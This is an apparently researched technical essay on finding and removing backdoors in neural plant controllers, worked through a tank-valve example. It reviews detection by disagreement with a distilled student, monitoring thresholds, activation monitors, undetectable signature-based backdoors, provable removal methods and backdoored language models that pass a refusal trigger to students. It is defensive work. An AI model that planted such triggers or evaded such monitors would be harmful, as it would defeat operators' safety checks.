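*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) defines a disagreement state as one in which two policies choose different actions, then runs each policy separately from that state for a fixed number of steps and compares where they end up. Comparing the policies over many steps would help with the tank, because opening the valve for one second barely changes the level. In a simulator, an inspector could run each controller for ten minutes with the false readings held in place and compare the levels.

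*Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (2022) also counts two policies as different if they prefer the same action but give it very different probabilities. It ignores states that neither policy is likely to reach, which is sensible for explaining normal behavior. A search for backdoors should include those states, because an attacker who falsifies sensor readings can produce combinations of readings that the plant never would.

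### Setting the threshold

If the student's ordinary errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a threshold of 3.9 points would give a false alarm in 1 state in 10,000, and a threshold of 4.9 points would give one in 1 state in a million. Real errors usually include more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, so the operator has to measure them, but even a threshold of 20 or 30 points would be far below the backdoor's 60 points.

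To be 95% confident that a threshold raises a false alarm in fewer than 1 state in a million, the operator would need about 3 million independent ordinary states with no false alarm, or 35 days of operation. In that time, the plant would also enter the trigger box about three times on average. If it did, an operator who assumed the log was clean and set the threshold just above the largest gap would set it above 60 points, and the monitor would never detect the backdoor.

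A threshold based on medians avoids this problem, because a few extreme values hardly affect a median. *PolicyCleanse* uses such a rule for total rewards, and applied to the signed differences e = T(s) − S(s) it becomes

threshold = median(e) + 4 · 1.4826 · median(|e − median(e)|)

with the corresponding limit on the negative side. The factor 1.4826 makes the last term equal to the standard deviation for normally distributed errors. For the tank, the threshold would be about 4 points, and three triggered states among 3 million would not noticeably change it. The operator could then examine all larger gaps in the calibration data instead of accepting them as normal.

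Ding, a statistician at the University of Minnesota, and co-authors developed a framework for detecting triggered inputs with a provable limit on the share of clean inputs it rejects. In a plant, such a limit would be useful only while operation resembled the calibration data. After replacing a pump or changing the product, the operator would have to measure the ordinary gaps between the original and its student again.

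The threshold also determines the smallest backdoor the operator can detect. If the trigger opened the valve only three points further than normal, the gap would look like an ordinary error. With the false readings held constant, the controller wouldn't correct the rising level, and the tank would still overfill, though about twenty times more slowly. Averaging the signed difference over many similar states could reveal a small, consistent shift, but the inspector would first have to group the right states together.

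### Screening the log

With one decision a second, the tank controller makes 86,400 decisions a day. The false-alarm rate therefore has to be very low before an alarm means much. The last column below assumes that every triggered state also raises an alarm:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | False alarms in a year | Share of all alarms caused by the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 86 a day | 31,500 | 0.1% |
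| 1 in 10,000 | About 9 a day | 3,150 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 6 a week | 315 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | One every 12 days | 31.5 | 50% |

An operator would soon stop investigating nine alarms a day if 99% of them were false. But with a stored log, the operator can sort the states by disagreement and start at the top, without setting a fixed threshold. The triggered states will come first unless the student makes errors of 60 points in normal operation. All four of their readings will also fall in the same narrow bands, which would be very unlikely for unrelated errors. The computation takes about a minute if each network can process a million queries per second.

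This works before any attack because the tank's trigger occurs naturally about once every eleven and a half days. If the trigger were a combination the plant never produced, the log would contain no triggered states until someone attacked. An unremarkable log is therefore good evidence against a backdoor in states the plant often visits, but it is no evidence about other states.

### A live monitor

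The operator could also run the student alongside the controller and compare their commands every second. This can catch triggers missing from the log, but it raises an alarm only once the trigger is present. An alarm in the first second leaves time to act if the tank takes minutes to overfill, but it may come too late if a robot is accelerating toward an obstacle.

Waiting for the gap to last several seconds before raising an alarm would remove many brief false alarms, but it would delay real alarms by the same amount. Multiplying the false-alarm rates for each second would overestimate the improvement, because plant conditions change slowly and a student that is wrong in one second is likely to be wrong in the next.

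Some monitors don't need a student. *BehaviorGuard* looks for drift in the distribution of a policy's actions, on the grounds that learning a backdoor as well as the normal task disperses the actions and makes extreme ones more common. It is designed for defenders who can't retrain the policy. In competitive games, a clean policy's actions also vary widely because of its opponents, so the same drift is weaker evidence of a backdoor. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* instead trains a classifier on clean episodes to recognize abnormal activations inside the network.

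### Searching for disagreement

An inspector can query the controller and the student on any combination of readings and search for the states where D(s) is largest, without waiting for the plant to produce the trigger. At a million uniformly random queries per second, finding one triggered state takes, on average, a fraction of a second for the tank, about seven hours if the trigger has eight readings, and about four months if it has ten.

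The student also supplies an expected command for every state, so an odd command can stand out even if the controller switches abruptly between operating modes.

Many random queries combine readings that never occur together in the plant. On these the student has to extrapolate, often badly, and the original may be extrapolating too. The large gaps found by a uniform search will therefore include far more false leads than those found in the log, so the inspector should set a separate threshold for the uniform search.

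A directed search tries to do better than chance. *Play to Grade* (2021) developed one for grading computer games that learners had programmed. It trains an agent to play in a way that reaches situations where the learner's game and a correct version behave differently, and rewards the agent for each difference larger than a tolerance δ. For two controllers, the corresponding reward would be

r(s) = 1 if D(s) > δ, and 0 otherwise.

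This reward gives no guidance until the agent first reaches the trigger box. Rewarding D(s) itself would help if the original's command began to change near the box. An inspector with both networks' weights can also calculate the direction in which D(s) increases and adjust the readings in that direction, but this fails where D(s) is flat.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are the best evidence that searching for disagreement can find a backdoor. Their student learned some of the teacher's backdoors from images generated by such a search. An inspector should keep the student fixed during the search, because training it on the states found would teach it the backdoor and remove the disagreement.

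### Examining a state

Once the inspector has a single state inside the box, they can find each edge by keeping three readings fixed and moving the fourth up or down until the original's command drops back to about 40%. By repeatedly halving the interval that contains the edge, they can locate it to within 0.1% of the sensor's range in about ten queries. The tank's box has eight edges, so finding them all takes about 80 queries.

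The result is the short rule that a readable tree would probably have left out, and an engineer can judge whether it makes sense.

The size of the gap doesn't show which controller is right. If the engineer knows of no physical reason for the command, the inspector can test its consequences in a trusted simulator. The simulator, like a formal proof, has to allow for false readings.

### Searches without a student

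Two methods look for backdoors in policies by searching for bad outcomes instead of disagreement, so they need no student. Both are designed mainly for triggers that are sequences of actions, such as an opponent's moves.

*PolicyCleanse* trains a second policy to play against the suspect agent and rewards it for whatever the suspect agent loses. In each run, this policy acts for 10 steps against a humanoid robot or 40 against a four-legged one. It then stands still for 50 steps to give a triggered agent time to fail. In the humanoid games, the method counts a fall as a sign of a trigger. For the four-legged robots, it first runs the suspect agent 500 times against an inactive opponent, then looks for losses beyond the median-based threshold above.

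The researchers tested 50 backdoored and 50 benign agents for each game and type of robot. Within 2,000 training iterations, the search found a working trigger from at least 11.6% of starting conditions for the four-legged robots and 36.6% for the humanoids. It found none in the benign agents. They counted an agent as backdoored if any run found a trigger, and they report that this classified every agent correctly. A full search took about six hours on one graphics card, although it usually found a trigger in less than half that time.

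They also report that three random starting conditions are enough to catch every backdoored agent. This is hard to reconcile with the lowest success rate, 11.6%. If each start succeeded independently at that rate, it would take 25 starts to have a 95% chance of at least one success, so an inspector would be wise to use many more than three.

The absence of false alarms among 50 benign agents is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the true rate for a game could still be as high as about 6%. All of the backdoored agents were networks with memory, while the benign agents had none in every game except sumo, so some of the difference in behavior might come from the architecture. In sumo, the backdoored agents were so fragile that an untrained probing policy could also make them fall, which made detection easier than it would be with a more careful attack.

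*Plan2Cleanse* uses tree search instead of a probing policy. At each step, the search tries either a random new action or one close to the most damaging action found so far. The defender needs a simulator to run the search. The paper reports a detection rate of over 99% in a humanoid game. In simulated mobile networks with a hard-to-activate trigger, the rate was more than 61.4 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods.

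*Plan2Cleanse* also uses the search results while the policy is running. When an opponent's action comes close to a known trigger, it runs a short search for a better response than the policy's own. This raised the win rate in a humanoid game from 35% to 53%, but repaired only part of the damage. The researchers acknowledge that a tree search can miss rare triggers, and suggest repeating it with different random seeds.

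They also tried to include *SHINE*, the method that recovers triggers by explaining failed runs. They used its official code for Atari games and corresponded with its first author, but could not reach the published performance, so *SHINE*'s high scores warrant some caution.

The two kinds of search would have different strengths for the tank:

| | Search for disagreement | Search for bad outcomes |
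|---|---|---|
| Needs | A student without the backdoor | A simulator and a measure of harm |
| First sign of the tank's backdoor | A gap of 60 points in one state | A rising level after the false readings have stayed in the box for some time |
| Misses | Backdoors that the student kept | Backdoors whose harm the simulator or the reward doesn't include |
| False leads | States in which the student is wrong | Failures that an ordinary controller would also have |
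| Tested on backdoored policies | Apparently not | Yes, in games and simulated mobile networks |

One second in the box reduces the reward by almost nothing, so a search for bad outcomes has to find a whole sequence of false readings. A search for disagreement can detect that one second directly. But a search for bad outcomes would also reveal a dangerous fault that the controller and the student share, so an operator with a good simulator has reason to run both searches.

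### When the original is right

Some large gaps will have nothing to do with a backdoor. The student is least accurate in states that are rare in its training data, such as start-ups, shutdowns and emergencies. If the student never learned to close the valve during a pressure surge, a surge will produce a gap of up to 40 points even though the original's command is correct. An operator who automatically replaced the original's command with the student's whenever the two disagreed would disable the emergency response.

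Comparing with other controllers could help separate the two cases. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) judges a suspect classifier by its median distance from a pool of clean reference networks. It sets the threshold with a second pool of deliberately poisoned networks, choosing the value that maximizes the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate.

For the tank, the operator could train several controllers in a trusted simulator, distill each one in the same way as the suspect controller, and record where each student differs from its controller. If clean controllers also differ from their students by 40 points during pressure surges, the suspect controller's gap there is unremarkable. If none of them differs from its student by more than five points inside the box, a gap of 60 points is hard to explain as a weakness of distillation. The operator could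 also plant backdoors in some of these controllers and measure how many the procedure finds. This would require a good simulator and considerable work, but much less than waiting for real attacks.

### When the student has kept the backdoor

The student can learn the backdoor if its training data contain the trigger or if the original's ordinary outputs carry traces of the backdoor. Its command inside the box is then also 100%, so the gap is zero and the log would show no alarm, just as it would for a clean controller. Training more students from the same original doesn't necessarily help, because they could all learn the backdoor in the same way.

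In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied how to tell what a student has inherited from its teacher. They backdoored language models to refuse ordinary requests containing the meaningless string "tq". They trained some teachers with the string always at the end of the request, and others with it between random words. They then distilled each teacher into a smaller model on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string.

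They tested every model on the same 120 requests with the trigger, without it, and with each of six other two-letter strings as controls. A model's selectivity is its refusal rate with the trigger minus its average refusal rate with the six controls. They also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers for the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the triggered ones.

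| Model family and trigger position | Teacher refuses, trigger / controls | Student refuses, trigger / controls | Student's selectivity | Selectivity without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96.3% / 51.4% | 16.1% / 18.6% | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Qwen, end | 99.5% / 99.0% | 95.0% / 43.7% | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama, random | 99.5% / 38.3% | 47.4% / 28.4% | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Llama, end | 100% / 70.6% | 96.9% / 5.8% | 0.910 | 0.886 |
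| Gemma, random | 99.9% / 14.1% | 79.2% / 25.5% | 0.537 | 0.098 |
| Gemma, end | 99.7% / 13.1% | 97.4% / 16.9% | 0.805 | 0.771 |

The control strings change the interpretation of several results. The Qwen teachers refused almost every time the trigger was at the end, but they did the same with nearly any other string. Without the controls, the backdoor would have seemed specific to the trigger when it was much broader.

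The position of the trigger mattered even more. When Sumit and colleagues moved the trigger inside the request, Gemma teachers trained with it at the end still refused 44%, 84% and 89% of the time in three training runs. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of such requests, but 85% to 88% when the trigger was at the end. Someone who tested only the trigger inside the request would have found a large disagreement and wrongly concluded that the student had mostly lost the backdoor.

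In Llama and Gemma, students trained without a teacher learned the trigger at the end almost as well as the distilled students did, so the 150 poisoned examples were enough to create the backdoor. The small Qwen student learned it only with the teacher's help. When none of the training prompts contained the trigger, selectivity stayed within 0.004 of zero in every family.

These experiments used one string and one type of refusal in fairly small language models. Sumit and colleagues recommend that an audit compare teacher and student on the same inputs, include clean and control versions, test several trigger positions, and train a student without the teacher. Each check has a counterpart for the tank.

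The inspector can give both controllers a pair of states that differ in only one reading, with one state inside the suspected box and the other just outside it. As a control, they can test boxes of the same size elsewhere in the sensor ranges. If the original also opens the valve fully in many of those boxes, it probably has a general fault instead of a specific trigger. A controller with a memory might respond to the four readings only during start-up or after a particular valve movement, so the inspector should insert them at several points in a run.

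The operator could compare the suspect controller and its student with a network trained without the suspect controller's commands. If the plant previously had a conventional controller, the operator could train this network on the old log, which pairs states with that controller's commands. The network would have no backdoor to inherit unless the old controller also opened the valve fully in the box, in which case there may be a legitimate reason for opening it. If the suspect controller and its student agree inside the box but both differ from this network by 60 points, the student has probably kept the backdoor. Ordinary gaps would be wider than those between the suspect controller and its student, since separately developed controllers may handle the same situation differently, but a 60-point gap would still be easy to see among differences of five or ten points.

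## What can be guaranteed when a backdoor is removed without being found?

Some methods provably remove a backdoor that nobody has found, but only if the correct behavior has a simple mathematical form or the trigger lies in directions along which clean data hardly vary. Ordinary distillation has no comparable proof, and a low attack success rate after a repair doesn't show that the backdoor is gone from the network's weights. For a controller, the most usable guarantee comes from deploying a model that a solver can check in full, because a proof about that model holds even if its teacher had a backdoor.

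### Backdoors that no inspector can find

Comparing a controller with its student exposes a backdoor only if the inspector can reach the trigger. Random queries reach the tank's box after 160,000 attempts on average, but an attacker can design a trigger that no feasible number of queries would reach. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors showed how to plant such a backdoor in any model by using a digital signature, which is also used to verify software updates. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The backdoored model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature and, if so, gives the attacker's output. An inspector without the secret key would practically never produce a valid signature by chance.

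According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), this works as long as one-way functions exist, which is a minimal assumption in cryptography. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

The tank controller has too few inputs for such a trigger. Four readings stored as 16-bit numbers hold 64 bits, while a signature in one widely used scheme takes 512 bits. A controller that receives the last few hundred readings would have room for a signature, although the attacker would have to control the readings' last digits exactly.

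Someone who examined the weights might still notice the signature check, so the 2022 paper also describes a backdoor that stays hidden from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. It applies to random-feature learning, in which the first layer has random weights and only the output layer is trained. The attacker draws the random weights from a slightly altered distribution that no efficient test can distinguish from the original. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the strongest version depends on the conjectured difficulty of Continuous Learning With Errors, the problem of recognizing a hidden periodic pattern in noisy data.

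This second result is much narrower than the first. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and that a later extension to arbitrary networks uses a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* adds that the 2022 paper didn't check whether someone without the key could find equally damaging inputs, so it is unclear how much of an advantage the key gives. A plant operator has little reason to expect this kind of backdoor in a purchased controller, but the results do rule out any general test for certifying that a model is free of backdoors.

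### What removal without detection means

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that a defender can sometimes remove even undetectable backdoors. They compare this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their notion of security is that the cleaned model should be essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. In its strongest form, the requirement is

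TV( M(f), G ) ≤ μ(s), for every suspect model f with an error of at most ε₀.

The procedure M makes random choices, so M(f) is the distribution of cleaned models it produces from f. G is a distribution of harmless models that depends on the task but not on f. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The bound μ(s) shrinks very quickly as the defender increases the security parameter s, which sets the amount of computation.

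If μ(s) is one in a billion, backdooring the original controller changes the probability of any behavior in the cleaned one by at most two in a billion. This includes opening the valve fully in a state the attacker chose. The cleaned controller may still make mistakes, but the attacker can't choose in which states.

The definition treats any malicious choice among sufficiently accurate models as a backdoor, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It requires only that the suspect model be accurate, which the defender can measure on labeled examples. The defender only has to take on trust that the true function, meaning the correct outputs for the task, follows a known kind of pattern and that the attacker does not control it.

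### Correcting answers with random questions

The proofs build on an idea from the 1980s called self-correction. Suppose that a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, so that results wrap around like the hours on a clock, and that it gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a user picks a random number u and has the program carry out each of the three operations in

(x + u) + (y − u).

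The u cancels, so the result is x + y if all three answers are right, which happens with probability 0.85³ ≈ 0.61. The user then repeats the calculation with new values of u and takes the majority answer, without ever finding out which inputs the program gets wrong. With 101 repetitions, the majority is right about 99% of the time, and with 501 it is wrong about once in ten million.

This simple version works only if the errors are scattered at random. An attacker could corrupt every sum that begins with one particular x. That would affect only a tiny share of all inputs, but the correction would fail for that x every time. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem by querying the suspect model only on inputs that individually look random. An attacker who has corrupted few inputs then can't have corrupted many of the answers.

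### Cleaning a whole model

A global method returns a complete cleaned model. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed one for functions of n yes-or-no inputs, coded as +1 and −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of the inputs. The method requires the true function to be close to one in which every weight is either zero or at least τ in size, a class that includes shallow decision trees. It also assumes that all combinations of inputs are equally likely. The defender proceeds as follows:

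1. Confirm that the suspect model's mean squared error is at most (τ/6)².
2. Query the suspect model to list the products that have large weights in it. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm does this without trying all 2ⁿ products.
3. Estimate the weight of each listed product from fresh, correctly labeled examples, and build the cleaned model from these estimates.

At the required accuracy, each weight in the suspect model is within τ/3 of the corresponding weight in the simple function. A weight of at least τ in the simple function is therefore at least 2τ/3 in the suspect model, and a weight of zero is at most τ/3. A cutoff between these values gives the same list for every suspect model that is accurate enough. The cleaned model takes only this list from the suspect model, so the backdoor cannot carry over.

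The suspect model helps because finding the right products from random examples alone can be very slow. For trees whose depth grows with the logarithm of n, researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can find them this way. Cleaning a sufficiently accurate suspect model, by contrast, takes polynomial time.

### Cleaning one command at a time

A local method returns only the cleaned output for one input. This is closer to what a controller needs, and Goldwasser and colleagues' simplest version applies when the correct output is nearly a linear function of n measurements. To find the command for a state x*, it takes these steps:

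1. Pick a state x at random from the whole permitted region.
2. Pick another state x′ on the straight line that runs from x* through x, choosing its distance so that x′, taken alone, is also uniformly random.
3. Ask the suspect model for its commands at x and x′, and extend the line through them back to x*.
4. Repeat with many pairs and take the median.

If r and r′ are the distances of x and x′ from x*, and f is the suspect model, each pair gives the estimate

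g = ( r′ · f(x) − r · f(x′) ) / ( r′ − r ).

For the tank, let x* lie inside the trigger box, where the suspect controller would open the valve fully. Suppose the controller commands 44% at a distance of 0.3 from x* and 48% at a distance of 0.6. The estimate at x* is then (0.6 · 44 − 0.3 · 48) / 0.3 = 40%, which is the correct command. The estimate doesn't use the controller's output at x*. Each query has a 6.25 in a million chance of landing in the box, and an occasional bad pair has little effect on the median.

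Randomized smoothing, a better-known defense, queries a model at many points close to x* and combines the answers. It can protect against small changes to the input, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt the whole neighborhood of x*. If x* is near the middle of the tank's box, all the nearby points could be in the box too.

Extending a line magnifies errors. If the two commands in the example are each wrong by one point in opposite directions, at 45% and 47%, the estimate becomes 43%, which is three points off. The theorem guarantees a command within δ of the linear rule only if both the suspect model and the linear rule are within δ/(20n) of the correct output on at least 99% of inputs. The attacker can still choose the result within the margin δ.

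Goldwasser and colleagues also refine the method by using correctly labeled examples to stop the attacker from shifting the average result, provided the noise in the correct outputs is harmless. For curved functions, they use more points on each line. With a polynomial of degree d, the error can grow by a factor of roughly (nd²)^d.

No method of removing a backdoor without finding it works for every task. If the correct outputs follow no pattern, the defender can't use the suspect model's answers on some inputs to infer the correct answers on others. Using the suspect model is then no better than training a new model from scratch on labeled examples.

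### Why distillation has no such guarantee

Distillation also queries the suspect model and builds a new one from its outputs, and for the tank it gives a weak bound. Suppose the suspect controller differs from an honest one only inside the trigger box. A random sample of 100,000 operating states misses the box about 90% of the time, and when it does, students distilled from the two controllers have the same distribution. The total variation distance between the students' overall distributions is therefore at most about 10%.

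That is far above one in a billion, and the bound gets worse with more data. With a year's log, it is almost 100%, so it rules out almost nothing.

The bound also requires the suspect controller to give exactly the honest commands everywhere outside the box, which the operator can't check. Wang and Zhao's backdoors probably break this condition, because they transferred to students through clean images. In the global method, the cutoff removes small differences between accurate suspect models, whereas distillation trains the student to copy such differences, including any that an attacker planted.

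### Could a near-linear controller meet the assumptions?

Many industrial controllers are linear by design. A proportional controller, for example, changes the valve position in proportion to the gap between the measured level and its target. Common extensions add the gap's running total and its rate of change, and the rule stays linear if these quantities are among the inputs. A neural controller trained for the same job could approximate such a rule while the valve is away from its end stops. The rule is not linear at the end stops, so the operator would have to apply the method only to a region where it is linear.

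The required accuracy is a bigger obstacle. With four readings, δ/(20n) is δ/80. Guaranteeing commands within 5 percentage points of the linear rule would require the suspect controller to be within 0.06 points of the correct command in 99% of states. If the controller is typically off by one point, the commands are only guaranteed to be within 80 points, which is useless for a valve. Real errors would probably be much smaller than this bound because random errors partly cancel in the median, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

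The theorem also measures accuracy over readings drawn uniformly from the region. To check that accuracy, an operator needs correct commands for combinations of readings that the plant may never have produced, and an operator who can supply those already has a good control rule. A linear rule for four readings has only five coefficients, so a few reliable commands would be enough to fit it without the suspect controller. The method would be more useful with thousands of inputs, because it doesn't need more queries as inputs are added.

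The algorithm would be fast enough to run for each decision. It uses 320 · s pairs, so with s = 20 it makes at most 12,800 queries per decision, which takes about 13 milliseconds at a million queries per second. However, the suspect controller has to stay in service to answer the queries, and there seems to be no published test of the method on a controller.

### Filtering what the policy observes

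The best-known provable defense for reinforcement learning is the observation filter from *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). It keeps only the d directions in which clean states vary most, called the safe subspace, so it removes any trigger that has no component in that subspace.

The proof bounds how much reward the filtered policy loses under attack:

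V* − V ≤ L / (1 − γ)² · √( λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D ) + ε

V* is the expected total reward of the best policy, and V is the expected total reward of the filtered policy. The λ terms are the variances of clean states in the discarded directions, and ε is the error from estimating the subspace with limited data. L limits how quickly the policy's output can change with its input, and γ, which is less than 1, sets the weight of future rewards.

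The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. If the reward in each step is between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if L times the square root is below 0.01. The proof also assumes that the policy acts like the best one on clean states and that its output changes gradually. The tank controller violates the second assumption because its command jumps from 40% to 100% at the edge of the box.

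*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* reports a test of the filter in the Atari game Breakout with a new trigger, a missing tile in the wall that the player has to knock down. The filter had removed the trigger used by Bharti and colleagues, a white square in a corner of the screen. The missing tile looks like part of the game, although the rules make that particular arrangement practically impossible. Because this trigger lay within the safe subspace, filtering did not improve the agent's score, and changing the number of directions made little difference. Running the method took several days, longer than training the agent.

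The tank has the same problem, because all four readings vary in normal operation and the trigger box consists of ordinary values of each. A filter removes nothing unless it drops a direction, and dropping one may remove information the controller needs.

### Watching the activations

The researchers who tested the missing tile proposed monitoring the policy's neurons instead, because a trigger that looks ordinary on the screen may still produce unusual activity inside the network. They tested this in a different environment, a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The trigger was a set of lava squares arranged in a cross, which made the agent walk into the lava.

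The detector records the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and uses it to set a normal range for each neuron. It flags a new episode if too many neurons leave their ranges. The best version, which set each range from the 2nd to the 98th percentile, caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without it.

These are good results for such a simple detector, but they probably overstate how well it would do in practice. The researchers compared nine sets of ranges and 80 thresholds on episodes with the trigger, which a defender wouldn't have. The defender could set the threshold from the false-alarm rate on clean episodes, but wouldn't know how many triggers the detector misses. If the tank's operator treated each hour as an episode, a 3% rate would mean about five false alarms a week. There is also no proof that a backdoor must produce unusual activity,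 and an attacker could train the network to avoid it.

### Controllers for radio networks

*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed test of filtering on industrial measurements. It studies mobile phone network controllers, which operators can buy from outside suppliers. The controller receives eight measurements, such as data rates and signal strength, at each of the last 20 time steps, for a total of 160 numbers. The defense keeps 20 directions estimated from clean data.

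It recovered all of the reward lost to each of four attacks when the trigger lay outside the safe subspace. This is close to a check of the algebra, because Uddin and colleagues had built these triggers by deleting any part of them inside the subspace. They then restored the deleted part, so that the triggers affected the same combinations of measurements as normal operation:

| Attack | Share of trigger outside the subspace | Reward recovered by the filter | Reward recovered by an autoencoder |
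|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

Uddin and colleagues recommend the share in the second column as a single measure of whether the defense will work. It predicts their results well, but calculating it requires the trigger, so an operator can't use it to decide whether to rely on the filter.

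An autoencoder is a network that compresses an observation and then reconstructs it. Uddin and colleagues trained one on clean data only, and its reconstructions removed most of the effect of all four triggers. An autoencoder can remove more than a linear filter because it learns which combinations of measurements normally occur together. It probably wouldn't remove a trigger like the tank's, which is rare but made of ordinary values, because a good autoencoder would reproduce it accurately. The autoencoder also has no proof like the linear filter's.

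The test was easier than real control because the controller had only two actions, a normal one and a harmful one, and the harmful one carried a penalty in most of the experiments. A defense that replaced every observation with the same clean one would presumably have recovered all of the reward too. The results therefore don't show that a filtered controller could still respond properly to changing conditions. The experiments also used recorded data, not a live network.

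The defense also needs clean data to estimate the subspace. When 10% of the data came from attacks, the filter's recovery for the BadRL attack in the table fell from 99.9% to zero because the subspace included the trigger. Triggers confined to the discarded directions still had no effect.

### Repaired networks can relearn the backdoor

A defender who can't prove that a repair worked usually relies on a low attack success rate. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether a low rate shows that the backdoor is gone by measuring how easily a repaired image classifier relearns it. They trained the repaired network for five epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 images, a few of which had the original trigger and the attacker's label. A network that never had the backdoor learns little from so few triggered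 examples, so rapid relearning suggests that the repair left some of the backdoor in place.

All five repair methods in the main experiments reduced the attack success rate to a low level, but all five repaired networks quickly relearned the backdoor when trained further. The average recovery in attack success rate was about 82% for ANP, which removes suspicious neurons, and about 85% for FST, a form of fine-tuning. Both were among the best methods available. Networks that never had the backdoor kept a low attack success rate after the same training.

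Backdoored networks also passed the relearning test when Min and colleagues repaired them using the real trigger, by fine-tuning them on triggered images with the correct labels. In one set of experiments on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 1.3% after this repair and 2.2% after the relearning test. So a repair can last, but this one requires knowing the trigger, which a defender usually doesn't.

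To find out why the other repairs were fragile, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired network with those of its backdoored original:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W_backdoored + t · W_repaired

After repair with the usual methods, the attack success rate rose above 20% once the backdoored network contributed more than half of the mixture. After repair with the real trigger, the rate stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored network contributed more than about 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that the usual repairs leave the network too close to the backdoored one, at a point where the trigger no longer works but a little training restores its effect.

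One proposed repair moves the weights further from those of the backdoored network. At each step, it calculates the correction for a network slightly closer to the backdoored one, where the trigger has more effect, and applies that correction to the repaired network. On CIFAR-10, attack success then averaged between 3.7% and 5.0% after the relearning test, and clean accuracy fell by about two points. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of images, the average was 7.5%, and one attack still worked 14% of the time. The method needs a reconstruction of the trigger, so it may not work if the defender can't produce a good one.

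The methods they describe don't include neural attention distillation (NAD) or students trained from random weights. NAD starts from the suspect network's weights, so it may well leave similar traces. A fresh student that never learned the backdoor should behave more like a clean network in this test, but one that picked up part of the backdoor from its teacher's outputs might relearn it faster. These are inferences, but an experiment could check them fairly easily.

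A repaired controller can relearn the backdoor only if its weights are updated again. If the operator regularly retrains the repaired tank controller on old logs, those logs still pair about thirty states a year with the attacker's command. That is a far smaller share than in Min and colleagues' test, so it might have no effect, but the operator could avoid the risk by not training on commands that the suspect controller issued. An operator who tests a repair on copies with planted triggers could also measure how quickly the copies relearn them.

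### Deploying a verified surrogate

An operator can also stop asking whether the backdoor is gone and prove that the deployed controller never does certain dangerous things. This is practical if the deployed model is a small surrogate, such as one of the trees that VIPER extracts for verification. For the tank, the operator might require that

the valve command never exceeds 60% when the level reading is above 30%.

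A solver can check this for every possible combination of readings. If the tree has inherited the backdoor, the check fails because the command is 100% even though the level in the trigger box is normal, and the solver identifies the branch responsible.

The proof doesn't depend on the teacher. It holds even if the teacher had a backdoor that no test could detect, or if the log used for extraction was full of triggered states. The operator doesn't have to assume that the correct control rule is linear, that the trigger is unusual, or that anyone has queried the controller often enough. This guarantee is narrower than Goldwasser and colleagues' because it covers only the written requirements, but it needs no assumption about the true function.

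A surrogate that meets those requirements may still give an attacker some influence. For example, one that commanded 60% inside the trigger box instead of the normal 40% would pass the check. If an attacker maintained the false readings, the tank would still overfill, although the extra inflow would be a third of what the original backdoor causes. A tighter limit would reduce the extra inflow further but might prevent the controller from responding properly to ordinary disturbances.

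The proof also succeeds if the surrogate has lost a useful behavior, such as closing the valve during a pressure surge. The operator can add this behavior as another requirement, and the check will then show whether the surrogate has it. A proof of safety doesn't show that the surrogate controls the tank well, so the operator still has to test its normal performance.

Proving that the tank never overfills is harder than proving a limit on the command. If an attacker can replace all four readings, no controller that relies on them alone can guarantee a safe level, because the readings no longer show how full the tank is. A proof about such a controller can establish at most how far the valve could open, and so how quickly the tank could fill.

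The proof applies only while the surrogate tree is running the controller's task. If the operator keeps the original network as a backup, or uses it for start-ups because the tree performs poorly there, the attacker can still use the backdoor whenever that network is running.

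## Is removal without detection acceptable for a plant controller?

Removing a suspected backdoor before finding it is acceptable as a first step, but the operator should still investigate. The tampered simulator or data may still be in use, other plants may run the same controller, and a distilled student may have lost emergency responses along with the backdoor. Going back to conventional control, if the plant can, is usually safer than putting a student into service, and the operator can then examine the original network offline.

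### Acting before anyone finds the trigger

An attacker could use the backdoor while an investigation is still under way, but the tank's operator can train a student on 100,000 logged states in an afternoon. The student probably won't inherit a backdoor like the one in the tank's controller, and the operator doesn't need to know where the trigger box is or whether it exists.

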